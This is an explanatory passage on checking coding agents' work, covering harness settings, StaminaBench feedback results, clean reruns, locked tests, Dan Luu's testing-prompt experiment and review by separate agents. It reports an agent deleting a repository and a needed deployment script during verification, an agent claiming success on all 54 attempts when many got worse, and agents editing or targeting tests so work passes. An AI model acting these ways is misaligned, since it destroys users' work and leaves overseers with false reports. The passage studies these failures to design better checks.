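The harness also has to act on a check's result. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares several settings for agents in simulated customer service. In one, the harness records a failed check but lets the action go ahead. In another, it sends the reason for the failure back to the agent for up to two new drafts, then lets the last draft through even if it still fails. Only the strictest setting blocks an action that fails the check.

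### A hundred changes with and without feedback

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much returning test failures to an agent can help. The agent builds a web server that stores records and answers requests, then receives up to 100 change requests in a row. Each change request includes several changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new kind of record. The benchmark tests the server after each turn, and the run ends when the agent can't pass the tests. The researchers paired seven open models with six harnesses and ran each pairing on 20 projects.

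Without feedback, the best pairing of model and harness passed only 6.2 turns on average, and GLM-5 in OpenCode passed 4.5. When the researchers returned the test failures to the agent and allowed two retries per turn, GLM-5 in OpenCode passed 57.0. They put the gain from feedback and retries at up to 12 times.

Retries alone helped much less. GLM-5 passed an average of 10.7 turns when its feedback showed only that something had failed. Qwen3.5-122B passed an average of 39.4 turns with detailed failure messages and 2.8 without them. A detailed message might state that the server had accepted an empty value in a required field.

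An agent can complete twelve times as many turns in a row without becoming twelve times as capable. If the chance of getting through a turn were constant, raising it from 82% to about 99% would increase the average run from 4.5 turns to 57. The feedback came from the same tests that graded the turn, so the experiment shows that agents can repair faults once a good test has found them, but most projects have no test suite that checks every new request so thoroughly.

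The harness also mattered. For the stronger models, results differed by up to a factor of six between the best and worst harness. GLM-5 passed 57.0 turns in OpenCode but 15.1 in Mini-SWE, even though Mini-SWE had done better than OpenCode without feedback. Some harnesses also ended runs for reasons unrelated to the code. OpenHands raises an error if the agent sends the same message four times in a row, and this ended as many as 13 of GLM-5's 20 projects. A badly designed stop condition can therefore end a run that the agent might have completed.

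### A clean copy of the exact commit

Code may pass its tests in the agent's folder because of something that exists only there, such as a file the agent didn't commit, a package it installed by hand or a process left over from an earlier run. To catch this, continuous integration can copy the exact commit into an empty environment, install only the listed dependencies and run the tests again. Jarmak recommends attaching each result to the version tested and discarding that result after any edit. If the result is stored only under the branch's name, someone can mistake it for a test of newer code.

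Running tests in a copy also keeps them from damaging the work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had instructions to verify its work and deleted a repository to prepare for another test. The deletion removed a script needed for deployment. The agent tried to rebuild what it had deleted but failed the task, which it had passed without the verification instructions.

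A clean rerun misses any fault the tests miss, and any difference between the test environment and the one people use. There is also little evidence of how much it helps. Jarmak grades the evidence behind each recommendation in the monograph and calls it thin for this part. That evidence includes one system that runs agents' work in isolated environments, but Jarmak omits the system's headline result because it conflicts with the range published for the same configuration.

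Better evidence supports the broader advice to judge the work rather than the agent's opinion of it. Jarmak cites an experiment by Park and Choi (2026) in which an agent made 54 attempts to improve its work and claimed success every time. A check that relied on the agent's verdict accepted all 54, although the work stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them.

### Tests that the agent cannot edit or see

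An agent that can edit the tests can make the library's reminder test expect the old fine. A project can prevent this by restoring the approved test files before the clean rerun. But if a test is out of date, someone with permission has to update it before correct code can pass.

Locked tests also don't stop an agent from writing code that works only for the tested inputs. Hidden tests can catch this, but like any tests, they can be too weak or too strict. Jarmak cites a study in which plausible but wrong patches were written for a benchmark and tests were added to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 19.71% of the patches that had previously passed, and the top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

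A simple way to test a check is to give it work known to be wrong. For one benchmark, Jarmak submitted answers that only repeated the instructions. Some grading programs awarded credit, and one gave full marks because it searched for words already in the prompt. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recommends testing a check on faults that the check's author didn't write, because authors tend to miss where their own checks are too strict.

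### Telling the agent how to test

In *agentic testing* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu tested whether a short instruction is enough to make an agent write good tests. He used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in each run the agent wrote an implementation of Zstd, a format for compressed data, in Rust. Luu compared 26 prompts. One gave no testing instruction, and most of the others named a method or tool. He also tried four skills, which are files of longer instructions. Each condition had 160 runs, half at medium effort and half at extra high, and the main score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

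No instruction clearly stood out, and the prompt without one scored above average. Several popular kinds of advice failed to help:

- Test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests before the code, led agents to write twice as many tests but gave worse results.
- Tools for mathematical proof made little difference because agents mostly proved things that were unlikely to be wrong.
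- "Make no mistakes" scored slightly above the plain prompt, but the agents behaved no differently, and Luu attributes the difference to chance.
- Three ready-made skills did not improve results. One of them raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at extra high.

Luu's own short skill scored highest, but agents almost never followed its instruction to work out risky results again in a fresh context.

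The agents' tests often had the same faults as their code. Zstd requires a program to read some data in the reverse of the order it was written, and agents often got this wrong. Many then tested the code on palindromes, which are the same in both directions, so the tests passed. When Luu asked agents to compare independent implementations, they wrote the same bug into both versions. When he asked for an audit, 151 of 160 agents reported a problem and changed something, but they often repeated their original mistake in the audit.

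A better test could find these bugs. Fuzzing runs a program on many random inputs, but most agents generated inputs that the program rejected immediately, which tested very little. Only 10 of the 160 agents generated well-formed random data, and about half of those 10 found real bugs.

Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking, since the results are noisy even with 160 runs. In a revised version of the post, *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, he reports similar results for the email protocol IMAP, with 40 runs per condition. The experiment is evidence against one-line instructions, not against the methods themselves. Luu says he can often get good tests by looking at what the agent did and typing a few more sentences, but he hasn't measured this.

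### Review by another agent or a person

A reviewer can notice problems that no test covers, such as the extra copy of the fine rule in `reminder`. Zhang and colleagues compared review by a separate agent with ways of having the original agent check its own work. They tested 17 designs with seven models. The table gives the range of average changes in success rate, in percentage points.

| What the harness adds | Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
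|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| A request to recheck or continue before finishing | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Review by a separate agent | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The reviewing agent started with a fresh context, read the task and the changes, and could run its own checks. It could return findings for the original agent to act on, but it couldn't edit the work. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) gives a reason for this restriction: a reviewer that repairs the work is no longer independent of it.

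All four review designs raised the average on both benchmarks, but the best one is less clear. The design with the largest gain on Terminal-Bench had the smallest on SWE-bench Verified. The steps between the published figures also imply that each benchmark had fewer than 30 tasks. The table doesn't show whether review is better than a stop hook that runs the tests itself, because none of the requests to recheck was such a hook.

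In 42 of Luu's audit runs, the agent had an independent agent review its work. These runs scored worse than the others, possibly because agents asked for help when the work was already going badly.

A reviewer misses an error if it makes the same assumption as the agent, and adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Jarmak cites an exploratory study in which groups of models chose an answer by vote. The right answer was among the candidates up to 32.3 percentage points more often than it won the vote. A person who knows what the library is meant to do may catch a misreading that several models share, but a person in a hurry can approve a change without running it.

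### Checking that the change arrived

Even a correct, well-tested commit can end up on the wrong branch, as in the misdirected merge described earlier. The last check should compare the tested commit with the one in the pull request, release or running service that the user named. This catches a misdirected push or a service still running the old build, but not a fault in the code itself.

*StateAct* (2026) describes a check for agents that operate computer applications. The checker sees the user's request and the machine, but not the agent's messages or its reasons for finishing. It has to find the file or record the request names, and evidence from a separate file the agent created doesn't count. If something is missing, the agent goes back to work, for up to three rounds.

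### When a check gives no answer

A check should be able to return "could not check" when the test environment doesn't start, a service is unavailable or the tests run out of time. Jarmak recommends that this result block the change without counting as a failure of the agent's work.

In the example at the start, suppose the check couldn't run on 10 of the 100 changes, and 6 of those 10 were right. Counting all 10 as passes would lower the share of accepted changes that are right from 88% to 84%. Counting them as failures would reject the 6 that were right and might send the agent looking for faults that don't exist.

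A "could not check" result is useful only if the check reserves it for cases it couldn't decide. *Bounded Loops* reports that one checker misused this result in 84 of 233 tests with deliberately introduced faults. The checker had diagnosed the problem but still returned "could not check", so the loop stopped when the agent should have tried again.

### Time, attention and tests that become targets

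Extra checks take computing time, and their cost varies widely. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, designs that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as the original agent. Separate review cost at most 1.25 times as much, including the revisions that followed. Long runs can be far more expensive. Sobal and colleagues estimate that testing one model and harness on their 20 projects would cost about $13,600 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $22,700 with GPT-5.5. Most of the benefit of retries came within the first five attempts, so limiting retries may lose little.

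Reviewers' time is harder to increase. In the opening example, the automatic check cuts the changes a person has to read from 100 to 65, but 8 of the 65 are still wrong. At the company that doubled its pull requests, people reviewed a smaller share of them. Running the automatic checks first leaves reviewers more time for changes where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

Measuring how often a check is wrong also takes work. In an example from Jarmak, 20 of every 1,000 results contain a clear defect. A random sample of 100 would include about two, so missing one of them would change the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. A team can learn more by testing the check on a deliberately collected set of known defects, then adjusting for how rare defects are in normal work.

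Detailed failure messages helped most in StaminaBench, but an agent that has seen the details of a hidden test can write code just to pass that test. A team can use one set of tests for feedback and keep another for the final decision. If the agent sees failures from the final set, the team needs new tests to judge the next attempt.
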